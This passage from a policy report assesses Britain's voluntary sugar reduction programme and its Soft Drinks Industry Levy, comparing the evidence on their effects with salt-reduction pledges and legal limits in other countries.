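| Puddings | 18.3 | 17.9 | −2.3% | −7.5% |
| Chocolate | 54.4 | 53.9 | −0.9% | +26.9% |
| All | 25.8 | 24.9 | −3.5% | +7.1% |

The figures for cakes and morning goods start from 2017 because the earlier data were poor, and the total for sugar sold excludes these products. Officials could not test whether any of the changes were statistically significant, so the smallest ones may be due to chance. The fall for sweet spreads happened mostly because people bought more peanut butter, which contains much less sugar than chocolate spread, and most peanut butter brands became sweeter over the period.

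Supermarkets cut sugar in their own products by 6.3 percent overall, compared with 1.0 percent for manufacturers' brands. But manufacturers sell relatively more chocolate and sweets, where sugar levels changed little. In seven of the ten categories, manufacturers made the larger cut.

The sugar content of food from restaurants and cafés fell by only 0.2 percent between 2017 and 2020. Calories per portion fell by 10.7 percent, but these figures come from company websites and do not account for how much of each dish people bought.

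### How sugar sales can rise while the average falls

Suppose a shop sells 100 kilograms of cereal containing 20 percent sugar and 100 kilograms of chocolate containing 50 percent. Together they contain 70 kilograms of sugar, an average of 35 grams per 100 grams. The cereal maker then cuts its sugar to 17 percent, while the chocolate recipe stays the same and chocolate sales grow to 116 kilograms. The shop now sells 17 kilograms of sugar in cereal and 58 in chocolate, or 75 in total. The average has fallen to 34.7 grams, but customers take home 7 percent more sugar. If they had bought the same amounts as before, the average would have fallen to 33.5 grams.

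Coyle, Little and colleagues (2020) found in *Sugar reduction* that the average sugar content of foods covered by Britain's voluntary programme fell by 3.0 percent between 2015 and 2019, while the total sugar sold in them rose by 2.6 percent. Chocolate sales grew by 16 percent. Britain's population also grew, so the amount of sugar sold per person did not change. The figures to 2019 are a better guide than the 7.1 percent rise in total sugar sold to 2020, because the final year included six months of the pandemic, when people ate more of their food at home.

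The final assessment estimates that average sugar content would have fallen by about 6.4 percent if each category had kept its 2015 share of sales. That is a fairer measure of how much companies changed their products, though still less than a third of the target. The 3.5 percent figure is closer to the change in what shoppers bought, but even it may overstate the fall. Dividing the official tonnage of sugar by the tonnage of food gives 26.0 grams per 100 grams in 2015 and 25.8 in 2020, a fall of less than 1 percent. This calculation is not strictly comparable with the 3.5 percent figure because it leaves out cakes and morning goods and includes products whose sugar content Kantar had to estimate.

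An academic team reached a more favourable result for 2015 to 2018. It estimated that average sugar content fell by 5.2 percent (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 9.4) and that sugar sold per person fell by 7.5 percent (2.8 to 13.1). Of the 50 leading companies it examined, 24 met the 5 percent target. The team's starting average was 28.7 grams per 100 grams, well above the official 25.8, so it was probably measuring a different mix of foods. Both analyses found large cuts in yoghurts and cereals and almost none in chocolate, but their results differ on whether people bought less sugar overall.

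### Why cereals changed more than chocolate

Salt makes up about 1 percent of a loaf. When British bakers cut the salt by a fifth, they had to replace only a quarter of a gram in every 100 grams of bread. A 20 percent sugar cut takes about 3 grams out of 100 grams of breakfast cereal, and the manufacturer can fill the gap with more grain. The same cut takes 11 grams out of 100 grams of chocolate, and the obvious replacements are cocoa and milk ingredients that contain fat. Fat has more than twice as many calories per gram as sugar, and companies were not supposed to increase saturated fat under the guidelines.

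Artificial sweeteners replace the taste of sugar but not its bulk, because they are so sweet that a tiny amount is enough. European rules, which then applied in Britain, allowed them only in certain foods, and only if the product had at least 30 percent less sugar and energy than the standard version. So a company could not add a little sweetener each year as it gradually removed sugar. Tedstone and colleagues report that some companies avoided sweeteners because they doubted that customers would accept them or because of these restrictions.

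Customers' expectations matter too. The final assessment acknowledges that cutting sugar can noticeably change the taste or texture of chocolate and sweets, which could hurt sales. Companies tried selling reduced-sugar chocolate alongside the original. Confectionery Production's *Public Health England figures show failure to cut sugar in confectionery* mentions a Cadbury Dairy Milk bar with 30 percent less sugar and Nestlé's Wowsome bars, which Nestlé had discontinued by 2020. Because the originals stayed on sale, these launches could have significantly reduced sugar consumption only if many customers had switched.

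Where recipes were more flexible, companies cut sugar in several ways. Tesco reduced the sugar in its Choco Snaps cereal from 32.1 to 27.4 grams per 100 grams and put a thinner chocolate coating on its ice cream sticks. The snack company Graze used chicory root to cut the sugar in a range of cereal bars by 32 to 60 percent. McVitie's cut the sugar in nine of its biscuits by only 2 to 10 percent.

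Technical limits cannot fully explain the results, because companies making similar foods cut sugar by very different amounts. Sainsbury's cut the sugar in its breakfast cereals by 23 percent, while Cereal Partners, which makes Nestlé's cereals, cut it by 6 percent. Sugar fell by 12 percent in Asda's biscuits and by 1 percent in Burton's. Among sweet makers, Mars Wrigley cut sugar by 13 percent and Haribo by 1 percent. Some of these companies may have started with sweeter products or sold a different range, but the gaps suggest that the slower ones could have cut more. Public Health England had discussed the targets with each part of the industry beforehand and judged them "challenging but achievable".

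Chocolate is harder to interpret. Mars, Mondelez and Nestlé each changed their average by 1 percent or less. Chocolate recipes may be very hard to change, or each company may have feared losing customers to the other two if it moved first. The sales data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Sugar levels fell at least slightly in all ten categories, although the fall in chocolate was small enough to be due to chance. Campaigners did not accept that the industry had reached its limit. Action on Sugar's *sugar reduction programme* calls for compulsory targets that would make every company reduce sugar gradually.

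### New recipes or new products?

A category's average sugar content can fall without any company changing a recipe. If a manufacturer replaces a cereal containing 30 percent sugar with one containing 15 percent, the average falls, but people who still buy the company's other cereals eat as much sugar as before. In a doctoral thesis funded by Public Health England, *The role of voluntary reformulation policy in reducing population consumption of sugar*, Clark (2025) tried to separate the effect of recipe changes from the effect of product launches and withdrawals. Clark used Kantar's data on breakfast cereals, sweets and chocolate from 2015 to 2018 to follow products that stayed on sale throughout, and compared them with products that companies launched or withdrew.

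Sugar content fell only in cereals, through both new recipes and product turnover. Clark found no evidence that single-serve sweets and chocolate had become smaller, or that people were buying less sugar in total from the three categories. None of the three routes had therefore produced a measurable change in sweets or chocolate by 2018. Companies had two years left to meet the final target, but the official figures for chocolate hardly changed in that time.

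Clark also reviewed the research on voluntary sugar programmes around the world and found only five studies, three of them about England. They reported small reductions in sugar, but Clark rated the certainty of this evidence very low. None measured whether people ate less sugar. The sugar programme had no equivalent of the urine surveys that tracked the salt programme, and Clark called the lack of a comprehensive independent evaluation a missed opportunity.

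### Monitoring without a penalty

The sugar programme had numerical targets, a public monitor and regular reports, but most categories fell far short of 20 percent, so monitoring alone was not enough. Public Health England's reports raised the chance of being caught (q in the soup makers' example), at least for companies that let it publish their results, but the penalty (F) stayed close to zero.

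The government issued warnings. In October 2020, Public Health England's *Third year of industry progress to reduce sugar published* quoted the agency's chief nutritionist, Alison Tedstone, saying that progress "remains too slow". It added that the government was "committed to further action if progress is not made". This threat was as vague as the one behind the Responsibility Deal. The same day, Andy Burman, chief executive of the British Dietetic Association, wrote in *Urgent action needed to reduce sugar intake* (2020) that the programme "needs more teeth". The final assessment came out in December 2022, a year late according to Action on Sugar's *NEW Report*. By then another government body had taken over the programme.

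The programme may have achieved something even though it missed its target. As with salt in bread, nobody knows how much sugar cereal and yoghurt makers would have removed without it. The timetable was also ambitious. British bread makers took about ten years to cut salt by a fifth, and the sugar target was the same proportional cut in five.

One part of the programme, covering milk-based drinks, carried a specific threat. The government had exempted these drinks from the soft drinks levy, and in 2018 it set a voluntary target of 20 percent less sugar by 2021. Sustain's *Calls for government action as sugar reduction target missed* points out that manufacturers were warned the levy would apply to them if they missed the target. By 2020 the sugar in ready-made milk drinks had fallen by 29.7 percent. That figure excludes the sugar naturally present in milk, which makes the fall look larger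 than it would on the measure used for foods. Sugar is also easier to replace in a drink than in a chocolate bar, but this did not guarantee a large cut, since sugar in ready-made yoghurt drinks fell by only 7.1 percent on a similar measure.

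## The British levy on sugary drinks

The British government chose to tax sugary soft drinks instead of giving their makers a voluntary target. George Osborne, then chancellor, announced the Soft Drinks Industry Levy on 16 March 2016, five months before the voluntary programme for food began, and companies started paying it on 6 April 2018. The average sugar content of soft drinks fell by about 44 percent between 2015 and 2019, whereas in the foods under the voluntary programme it had fallen by only 3.5 percent by 2020. This comparison makes the levy look more effective than it was, because sugar is easier to take out of a drink than out of a chocolate bar, and sugar in drinks was already falling. But some of the evidence for the levy does not depend on comparing drinks with food.

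### How the levy works

Companies that produce or import soft drinks with added sugar pay the levy. In 2018 they paid nothing on drinks with less than 5 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres, 18p a litre on drinks with at least 5 but less than 8 grams, and 24p a litre on drinks with 8 grams or more. Pure fruit juice, milk-based drinks and drinks from companies that sold less than a million litres a year were exempt. By March 2026 the UK government had raised the rates to 19.4p and 25.9p.

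Ministers wanted the levy to encourage companies to take out sugar, sell smaller portions and market their low-sugar drinks, according to the UK government's *Soft Drinks Industry Levy Review* (2026). The levy therefore has thresholds, and companies had two years' notice. Most taxes on sugary drinks aim instead to make customers buy less by raising prices.

The table shows the tax on one litre of three drinks. The first is typical of the sweetest drinks on sale. The last column shows a hypothetical flat tax of 0.226p per gram of sugar, chosen so that the tax on the sweetest drink is still 24p.

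| Sugar per 100 ml | Sugar in a litre | Levy in 2018 | Levy in March 2026 | Flat tax on sugar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.6 g | 106 g | 24p | 25.9p | 24p |
| 7.9 g | 79 g | 18p | 19.4p | 17.9p |
| 4.9 g | 49 g | 0p | 0p | 11.1p |

In 2018, a company that cut the sugar in its drink from 10.6 to 4.9 grams per 100ml saved 24p a litre under the levy. It would have saved 12.9p under the flat tax. The difference was even greater close to a threshold. Going from 5.1 to 4.9 grams, a change few customers would taste, removed the whole charge of 18p a litre but would have saved less than half a penny under the flat tax.

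The drawback is that companies save no tax from sugar cuts that do not cross a threshold. A drink cut from 10.6 to 8.1 grams is still taxed at the top rate, and a company whose drink has reached 4.9 grams has no tax reason to go lower. In *Assessing recent changes to the Soft Drinks Industry Levy*, a report for the Institute for Fiscal Studies, Brogaard and Vyas (2026) call this structure hard to justify in economic terms. If each gram of sugar does similar harm, a drink with 7.9 grams should be taxed more than one with 5. They add that the government chose the thresholds after long discussions with the industry about what was technically feasible, and that many other countries charge one rate per litre on any drink that contains sugar. Under that kind of tax, a company saves nothing unless it removes all the sugar.

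### New recipes before the first payment

Many companies changed their drinks before they owed any tax. Scarborough, Adhikari and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of the announcement and implementation of the UK Soft Drinks Industry*, collected the sugar content of drinks from supermarket websites between September 2015 and February 2019. They projected the trend from before the announcement and compared it with the actual figures. Before the announcement, 51.7 percent of the drinks the levy could apply to had more than 5 grams of sugar. Fifty days before the tax began, the share was 19.5 percentage points below the projected trend. Fifty days after, it was 30.7 points below. By February 2019 it was 33.8 points below, and 15.4 percent of drinks still had more than 5 grams.

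More than half of the eventual change had reached the shelves before the tax began, and about nine-tenths within 50 days of it. Little changed in the weeks after the announcement, and the fastest change came just before the start date. This timing makes sense because a new recipe saved no tax until April 2018. Drink companies were responding to a law that set a date, a threshold and a tax rate, while makers of sugary food had heard only that the government might consider "alternative levers".

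The government had forecast that the levy would raise £520 million in its first year, but it raised £240 million, according to the UK government's *Strengthening the Soft Drinks Industry Levy* (2025). Receipts fell short because so many drinks had already dropped below 5 grams of sugar per 100 ml.

Supermarkets cut sugar before the big brands did, as they had with salt in bread. Sugar in their own-brand drinks was falling before the announcement, and by the time the tax began only 6.9 percent of those drinks were above the threshold. Among branded drinks, the share fell from 57.9 percent before the announcement to 17.6 percent in February 2019, dropping sharply when the tax started.

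These percentages are good evidence of what companies did, but not of how much sugar people bought, because they count every product equally, regardless of sales. They also combine new recipes with new products that replaced old ones.

### Companies that kept their recipes

Some companies left their best-known drinks alone. In *Reductions in sugar sales from soft drinks in the UK*, Bandy, Scarborough and colleagues looked at the ten companies whose drinks contained the most sugar in total. Of the eight that made drinks of the kind the levy covers, six had reformulated or withdrawn more than half of those drinks by 2018. Red Bull barely changed the sugar content of its products and sold more of them. Coca-Cola kept its recipe and made some packs smaller, according to Simply Business' *How does the sugar tax impact businesses*. The levy is charged by the litre, so a smaller bottle is taxed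 less but at the same rate. The total sugar in the drinks Coca-Cola sold still fell by 17 percent between 2015 and 2018 while its sales volume rose, which can happen when a company sells more of its low-sugar drinks.

For a strong brand, paying the levy may be cheaper than changing the recipe. Scarborough and colleagues found that drinks in the top band cost an average of £2.51 a litre before the tax, so the levy of 24p a litre was about a tenth of the price. On a 250-millilitre can of energy drink, it was 6p. A company that believes its customers are attached to the taste can reasonably expect to lose more than that by changing the recipe. As a result, the sweetest drinks stayed about as sweet as before, averaging 10.8 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres in 2015 and 10.6 in 2018, though people bought fewer of them.

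Holdouts like these weaken a levy less than they weaken a pledge. A drinks company that keeps its old recipe has to pay the levy whatever its rivals do, while the soup maker that kept its recipe faced no such charge.

Studies disagree about how much of the tax customers paid. Scarborough and colleagues estimated that prices in the top band rose by only 31 percent of the levy, while drinks in the lower band became cheaper and untaxed drinks slightly more expensive. Dickson, Gehrsitz and Kemp later found that companies passed on the full amount, according to Brogaard and Vyas. The earlier estimate gave unpopular drinks the same weight as popular ones, which may explain some of the difference.

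### Three ways to measure the fall in sugar

The average sugar content of drinks, weighted by sales, fell from 4.4 grams per 100 millilitres in 2015 to 2.9 grams in 2018, according to Bandy and colleagues, who combined sales figures with the sugar content of each brand. These averages are low because they include bottled water and diet drinks. The UK government reports a fall of 47 percent between 2015 and 2024, but only for drinks within the scope of the levy. Neither figure excludes the fall that would have happened without the levy, and Bandy and colleagues say they did not measure the levy's effect.

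Total sugar sold in soft drinks fell along with their average sugar content, whereas in food only the average fell. The UK government cites a 35.4 percent fall in the sugar sold in soft drinks between 2015 and 2019, a period in which their average sugar content fell by 43.7 percent. Together these figures imply that the volume of drinks sold rose by about 15 percent, which helps explain why the levy did companies little lasting harm.

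Comparing household purchases with a counterfactual is the only one of the three measures designed to isolate the levy's effect, and it gives by far the smallest number. Rogers, Pell and colleagues (2023), in *Changes in soft drinks purchased by British households*, used the weekly shopping records of about 22,000 households. They projected the trend from the two years before the levy was announced and used purchases of toiletries, which the levy could not affect, to control for general changes in shopping. In March 2019 households were buying 8 grams less sugar a week in soft drinks than projected, a difference of 2.7 percent (95 percent confidence interval 0.8 to 4.5). They were buying 2.6 percent more drink than projected.

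The paper corrects a 2021 version that the researchers retracted after finding that they had calculated one of their statistical weights the wrong way round. Estimates from the earlier version should no longer be used.

The 8-gram reduction is the net result of larger shifts. Compared with the projection, households bought 16.2 grams less sugar a week in drinks from the top band and 11.5 grams less in drinks from the lower band. They bought 19.2 grams more in untaxed drinks that contain some sugar, including those just below the threshold. Much of the sugar had moved into products such as a reformulated lemonade with 4.9 grams per 100 ml.

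### Why the estimates are so far apart

Without adjustment, the same shopping records show a much larger fall. Households bought an average of 364 grams of sugar a week in soft drinks in the two years before the announcement and 307 grams in the first year of the tax, a drop of 16 percent. The projected trend accounts for most of this drop, because purchases of the sweetest drinks were already falling steeply before March 2016.

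The result therefore depends on whether that decline would have continued, and Rogers and colleagues accept that it might not have. They also suggest that companies may have cut sugar before the announcement because they feared a tax. This is plausible, as Public Health England publicly recommended one in October 2015. If that fear contributed to the earlier decline, treating the decline as background will underestimate the combined effect of the tax and the threat of it.

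Dickson, Gehrsitz and Kemp reach a much higher figure. They estimate that the levy cut the calories people bought in soft drinks by about 18 a day per person, with nearly 80 percent of the reduction coming from new recipes, and Brogaard and Vyas accept this estimate. The lower estimate of 8 grams of sugar a week per household works out at about 2 calories a day per person. Eighteen calories is about 4.5 grams of sugar, nearly as much as the entire fall in sugar sales that Bandy and colleagues recorded between 2015 and 2018. The lower estimate leaves out drinks that people bought and drank away from home, but this is unlikely to explain a ninefold gap. It is safer to conclude only that the levy reduced the sugar people bought, by an amount that remains uncertain.

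The announcement of the tax clearly led companies to change their recipes, but there is no sign in the household data that, before the tax began, it had reduced the sugar people bought by more than the existing trend. In March 2018, just before the start date, households were buying 1.4 percent more sugar in soft drinks than the earlier trend predicted. The amount fell relative to the trend only after the tax began.

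The effect also varied by household income and between households with and without children. *Changes in household purchasing of soft drinks* (Rogers, Cummins and colleagues, 2025) extended the analysis to November 2019, 19 months after the tax began. The overall effect was almost the same, at 2.6 percent less sugar. But households with incomes below £20,000 bought 14.0 percent less than projected, and households with children 13.7 percent less. Households with incomes above £50,000 bought 3.4 percent more, and those without children 5.0 percent more.

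The poorest households had been buying the most sugar in drinks, so a larger effect among them is believable, but the exact size of the effect in each income group is less certain. The average of the separate results, weighted by the number of households in each group, is a fall of about 13 grams a week, while the analysis of all households together found 7.5. Each group has its own projected trend, and small errors in a trend become large after three and a half years.

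### Effects on children's health

In January 2023 some of the same researchers published a study of childhood obesity in *PLOS Medicine*. They used England's National Child Measurement Programme, which records the height and weight of more than a million state primary school children a year, at ages 4 to 5 and 10 to 11. Again they projected the trend from before the announcement and compared it with obesity rates up to 19 months after the tax began. Among girls aged 10 and 11, obesity was 1.6 percentage points lower than projected (1.1 to 2.1), a relative reduction of 8 percent. The difference was larger in the most deprived areas. They found no overall reduction among boys of the same age or among the younger children.

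The difference between girls and boys is a reason for caution. Boys buy the same reformulated drinks, so if less sugar in drinks had caused the fall among girls, boys would probably have shown some effect too. The fall is also surprisingly large, given that households with children were buying about 56 grams less sugar a week than projected, or 8 grams a day for the whole family, although children also buy drinks outside the home. The levy applied across the country, so the researchers could not compare English children with an untaxed group, and anything else that affected older girls in those years could have contributed.

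The evidence on teeth relates more directly to the levy's purpose, since sugary drinks cause decay. The UK government cites research that found a 12 percent relative reduction in hospital admissions for extracting decayed teeth among people aged 18 and under. The reduction was 28.6 percent among children under 5 and 5.5 percent among those aged 5 to 9.

Obesity has not fallen. In the 2024/25 school year, 10.5 percent of children aged 4 to 5 were obese, the highest rate since measurement began in 2006 apart from the pandemic peak. Among those aged 10 to 11, the rate was 22.2 percent. The rates might have been higher without the levy, but soft drinks are only one source of sugar.

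### Comparing the levy with the voluntary programme

Up to 2019, the sugar sold in soft drinks fell by more than a third, while the sugar sold in foods under the voluntary programme rose by 2.6 percent. Both policies had numerical thresholds or targets, official monitoring and several years' notice. Unlike the food programme, the levy was compulsory and made companies pay if they left their sugary drinks unchanged. These two features may not explain the whole gap, because drinks differ from food in other ways.

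The most important difference is that a drinks company can replace sugar with sweetener and water, while a chocolate maker cannot. Many customers were also used to diet drinks. Brogaard and Vyas report that drinks with less than 4.5 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres made up 62 percent of the volume sold before the levy and 74 percent afterwards. No chocolate maker had a low-sugar product that was as popular. Replacing sugar with sweeteners has critics, and Rogers and colleagues note that the World Health Organization advises against using sweeteners to reduce the risk of chronic disease.

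Sugar in drinks was also falling before the levy, partly because some companies had publicly pledged to cut it. The government was running a public health campaign at the time, and the press was paying more attention to sugar. These influences also applied to food, but drinks companies could respond to them more easily.

Even so, some of the evidence is hard to explain without the levy, most clearly the amount of sugar in the new recipes. Drinks with between 4.5 and 5 grams of sugar made up 2 percent of the volume sold before the tax and 10 percent afterwards. Health campaigns, better sweeteners and changing tastes might all lead a company to use less sugar, but only the tax gives it a reason to stop just short of 5 grams.

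Drinks outside the levy changed much less. Scarborough and colleagues found that the share of drinks with more than 5 grams of sugar ended up 33.8 percentage points below its earlier trend among drinks that the levy could apply to, and 7.9 points below among exempt juices and milk-based drinks. The comparison is helpful but not decisive evidence of the levy's effect, because a company cannot reformulate pure orange juice and still sell it under that name.

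Comparing the levy with a voluntary scheme for drinks avoids the problem of comparing drinks with food. Scarborough and colleagues mention an Austrian public health campaign that encouraged companies to reduce sugar in soft drinks voluntarily. Over seven years, the number of drinks below the campaign's threshold of 7.4 grams rose by 13 percent. Austria is a different market and its threshold was less strict, so the two results are not exactly comparable. But Austrian companies, like British ones, could use sweeteners, and they still moved slowly.

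Britain's experience with milk-based drinks suggests that the threat of a tax is sometimes enough to make companies act. Makers of ready-made milk drinks cut sugar heavily while the levy was only a threat. Makers of other soft drinks also did much of their reformulation before the tax took effect. In both cases, companies knew what the tax would be and how to avoid it.

There is still a fairly strong case that the levy made drinks companies change their recipes further and faster than they otherwise would have. It is much weaker evidence of how a levy would affect chocolate or biscuits. Where sugar is hard to replace, more companies might do what Red Bull did, and a tax would then have to work by raising prices. The industry's warnings about its future look exaggerated. Rogers and colleagues cite research that found no lasting damage to the share prices or turnover of British soft drinks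 companies.

### The changes due in 2028

The levy weakened in its first years because the government left the rates unchanged while prices rose. By early 2025 the top rate of 24p was worth 18.7p in 2018 money, according to Brogaard and Vyas. The government is now raising both rates each April until 2029, by amounts that include inflation. Brogaard and Vyas expect the top rate to be worth 23.5p in 2018 money by then, slightly less than at the start.

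In April 2025 the government also proposed lowering the threshold from 5 to 4 grams and ending the exemption for milk-based drinks from April 2027. Health organisations supported the plan. Drinks companies objected that they had already reformulated to meet one threshold and that the government was "moving the goalposts". Some said they could not make a 4-gram version that customers would accept.

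In November 2025 ministers compromised on a new threshold of 4.5 grams. The changes will take effect on 1 January 2028. The levy will extend to milk-based drinks with added sugar and to sweetened plant-based alternatives such as oat drinks, with an allowance for the sugar naturally present in milk. Milkshakes that cafés prepare on the spot will stay exempt. The draft law in the UK government's *Soft Drinks Industry Levy changes* also exempts drinking yoghurts made almost entirely of fermented milk.

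The half-gram concession mattered to some of the largest brands. The Grocer, a trade magazine, listed Pepsi, Fanta and Lucozade among the winners. Dr Pepper, at 4.9 grams, was among the drinks that would become taxable under the new threshold.

Brogaard and Vyas expect the changes to cut the average person's intake by only about 0.3 calories a day. The reform newly taxes a smaller part of the market than the original levy did, and most companies can avoid the tax with a small cut in sugar. In their model, sugar from soft drinks falls by 2.1 percent if no company reformulates, but by only 1.1 percent if companies reformulate about two-thirds of the newly taxed drinks. Reformulation can achieve less than a higher price because a drink that goes from 4.9 to 4.4 grams avoids the tax and keeps its price, so its buyers have no new reason to switch to a diet version.

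The reform also leaves the tax on the sweetest fizzy drinks unchanged, so they become slightly cheaper compared with the drinks it newly taxes. Brogaard and Vyas calculate that raising the top rate by about 7p a litre would reduce average sugar consumption by as much as the reform would. Its effect on the households that get the largest share of their calories from sugar would be 50% larger.

Lowering the levy's threshold also creates a problem that could arise with any threatened penalty. Companies that spent money to get just below 5 grams now have to spend more to get below 4.5. If they expect the government to move the threshold again, or to give way again under pressure, they may wait. The government has tried to reassure them by promising no further changes to the levy in this Parliament.

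The government has also declined to extend the levy to food, citing "significant practical difficulties". Some of these difficulties are real. A single threshold could not work for both yoghurt, with about 11 grams of sugar per 100 grams, and chocolate, with 54. Each type of food would need its own threshold, and Brogaard and Vyas warn that companies would try to get their products reclassified into a lower-taxed category. A flat tax per gram of sugar would avoid this, but would give companies less reason to make a large change to a recipe.

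Drinks companies complain that they are being singled out. One respondent to the consultation pointed out that soft drinks supply only 6.3 percent of the sugar in people's diets. For food, the government says it will rely on voluntary and regulatory measures, including the delayed plan for mandatory reporting by large companies.

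## Salt pledges and legal salt limits in other countries

Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States have relied on voluntary commitments to reduce salt, as Britain has, while South Africa and Argentina have set mandatory limits. Most of the voluntary schemes produced small cuts that faded after a few years. Compliance with Argentina's law is high, but most companies may have needed to change little to meet the limits, so compliance is weaker evidence of success than it seems.

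These countries mostly count sodium, the part of salt that raises blood pressure. A gram of salt contains about 400 milligrams of it.

### A worldwide pledge, checked in Sydney

In 2008, some of the world's largest food and drink manufacturers founded the International Food and Beverage Alliance (IFBA), under pressure from governments and the World Health Organization (WHO) to make food healthier. Its members promised to reformulate their products, but each company had its own sodium goals, and there was little public reporting on whether they met them.

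In *Changes in Sodium levels of processed foods* (2020), Ndanuko, Dunford and colleagues at the George Institute for Global Health in Sydney compared the sodium levels on the labels of Australian foods sold in the same four supermarkets in 2013 and 2017. Ten of the 16 companies in the study were IFBA members.

| Companies | Products | Change in average sodium (mg per 100 g) | 95% confidence interval |
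|---|---|---|---|
| 10 IFBA members | 3,015 | −17 | −82 to +48 |
| 6 other companies | 1,580 | −52 | −106 to +3 |
| All 16 | 4,595 | −28 | −75 to +19 |

None of these changes is statistically significant, though the median for the six other companies did fall significantly, by 30 milligrams. The study found no clear fall in salt among the members, but their interval is wide enough to include a substantial cut. Among the members, PepsiCo reduced the median sodium in its savoury snacks by 78 milligrams, and Unilever reduced it in its soups by 20 milligrams.

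The study began five years after the pledge, so it would have missed any cuts that companies made straight away. It also counted every product equally, regardless of how much people bought. The six companies outside the pledge are not a true control group, because they sold a different mix of foods.

Ndanuko and colleagues blame the fact that the pledge was voluntary and carried no sanctions. That is plausible, but their data cannot test it, because companies outside the alliance faced no sanctions either and did no worse. Bruce Neal, one of the researchers, said in The George Institute's *Self-regulation leaves bad taste as food industry fails to drop the salt* (2020) that "voluntary pledges are not enough" and that the government should step in, probably with regulation. He pointed out that similar products varied widely in salt, so lower-salt versions were technically possible.

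*The relationship between voluntary product (re) formulation commitments and changes* scored the commitments of Canada's top packaged food and drink companies and tracked their products from 2013 to 2017. Companies with stronger commitments did not improve their products more than the others.

The IFBA has since made its pledge more precise. According to Global Nutrition Report's *Meet maximum salt content targets 2025 and 2030*, members now share a set of maximum salt levels for 40 kinds of packaged food. Each company chooses categories that make up at least 75 percent of its relevant sales volume, and 90 percent of the volume in each category must meet the 2025 limit. A company can therefore keep the pledge with as little as 67.5 percent of its relevant volume under the limits. For the 2030 limits, the share required in each category falls to 75 percent, which lowers the minimum to about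 56 percent. The volume that doesn't have to meet the limits can include all of a company's saltiest foods.

Members collect their own data, as British companies did under the Responsibility Deal. The alliance's progress figure was 83.3 percent in September 2023, up from a stated baseline of zero in 2021. The true baseline was probably higher, because some products were surely below the limits already.

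### Government targets in Australia, Canada and New Zealand

Australia's government has also set its own voluntary targets. The first covered bread, breakfast cereals and processed meats, and were due in December 2013. In *An Evaluation of the Effects of the Australian Food and Health Dialogue*, Trevena, Neal and colleagues (2014) followed 1,849 of these foods from 2010 and found that the average sodium content of bread fell. Ndanuko and colleagues, who criticise voluntary schemes, accept that the programme had some initial success but say it later lapsed.

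Australian manufacturers had been cutting salt for much longer than that. *Changes in the Sodium Content of Australian Processed Foods* reports that sodium in a sample of foods fell by 23 percent between 1980 and 2013. Some of the improvement after 2010 might therefore have happened without targets.

The government tried again in 2020, with targets for 27 kinds of food and four years to meet them. In *Assessing the impact of voluntary food reformulation targets*, Coyle, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that the share of products meeting the targets rose from 50.0 percent in 2019 to 57.5 percent in 2022, halfway through the period. The share rose much more for bread, from 41.3 to 63.3 percent, and seven of the ten largest manufacturers improved.

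The targets were easier than the government had intended. It had meant to set each one at a level that a third of products already met, but half met them before the programme began. Much of the progress came from new products. Among products on sale in both years, the share that met the targets rose by only 3.8 percentage points, compared with 9.9 points among products that companies launched or withdrew. Coyle and colleagues suspect that companies were reluctant to change the taste of their best-sellers. Australia's statistics bureau estimated that the progress so far would cut the average adult's sodium intake by 8.3 milligrams a day, or about 0.4 percent. In an earlier model, meeting every target cut intake by 107 milligrams a day.

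*Sodium in Canadian processed foods between 2010 and 2020* describes limited progress towards the Canadian government's voluntary targets up to 2017. Over the next three years, sodium rose in 46 percent of major food categories and fell in only one. In New Zealand, processed foods averaged 436 milligrams of sodium per 100 grams in 2003 and 433 in 2013, according to *Changes in the Sodium Content of New Zealand Processed Foods* (Monro, Ni Mhurchu and colleagues, 2015).

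### New York's national targets

The first big American scheme began in 2009, when New York City's health department brought together about 100 health organisations to set sodium targets for the whole country, with the goal of a 25 percent cut in five years. According to the department's *National Salt Reduction Initiative*, the initiative held a year of technical meetings with the industry, then published targets for 2012 and 2014 covering 62 kinds of packaged food and 25 kinds of restaurant food. Companies chose which targets to work towards, and the department named them on its website to recognise them. It judged packaged food by sales-weighted average sodium and built its own databases to check progress.

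The scheme therefore had numerical targets and an outside monitor, like the Food Standards Agency's programme in Britain, but a city health department could not threaten the industry with a national salt law.

*US Food Industry Progress during the National Salt Reduction Initiative* (Curtis, Clapp and colleagues, 2016) assessed top-selling packaged foods in 61 categories. The Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a campaign group that wants compulsory limits, summarised the results in *National salt reduction initiative yields modest 7% decline*. By 2014, 26 percent of the categories had met their 2012 targets and 3 percent had met their 2014 targets. Wang, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) later found that salt levels fell 8.5 percent across 54 categories between 2009 and 2018. Companies had reformulated most of the leading products early on, and made few further reductions after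 2012.

An 8.5 percent fall in the sodium in packaged food is worth having, although neither study could show how much of it the initiative caused. Americans' total sodium intake fell by less. *Temporal Trends in Dietary Sodium Intake Among Adults Aged ≥19 Years* reports that American adults consumed an average of 3,521 milligrams a day in 2003–04 and 3,468 in 2015–16, a fall of 1.5 percent.

### Campbell puts the salt back

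Campbell decided in 2011, while New York's initiative was running, to put salt back into its Select Harvest soups. The cuts it reversed predated the initiative and had begun as a commercial plan. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Campbell to roll out 40 new or revised soups* (2007) reports that the company was working towards 480 milligrams of sodium a serving, the most that federal rules allowed in a soup with a "healthy" claim on its label. Managers had worried that lower-sodium soups would only take sales from the ordinary ones, but Campbell said that 35 to 45 percent of the new soups' sales were additional.

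Denise Morrison, who later announced the reversal, oversaw the cuts. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Denise Morrison* (2008), the company had reformulated more than 85 recipes since 2006, and 48 varieties were about to reach the 480-milligram limit. The label rule worked a little like the thresholds in Britain's drinks levy, because a soup with 490 milligrams could not carry the health claim. But a health claim benefits a company only if it helps sell soup, whereas a levy costs the company money whatever its customers think.

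By July 2011 Morrison had concluded that the salt cuts had gone too far. FoodNavigator-USA's *Campbell’s to add back sodium to combat soup sales slump* (2011) reported that Campbell would move from "sodium innovation" to "taste-oriented innovation". Campbell changed the recipes of 46 soups, including the 31 Select Harvest soups. It left its Healthy Request soups unchanged and added eight varieties to that line. One stock analyst, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New Campbell's CEO* (2011), called the news "awesome" and said that "low sodium was overdone".

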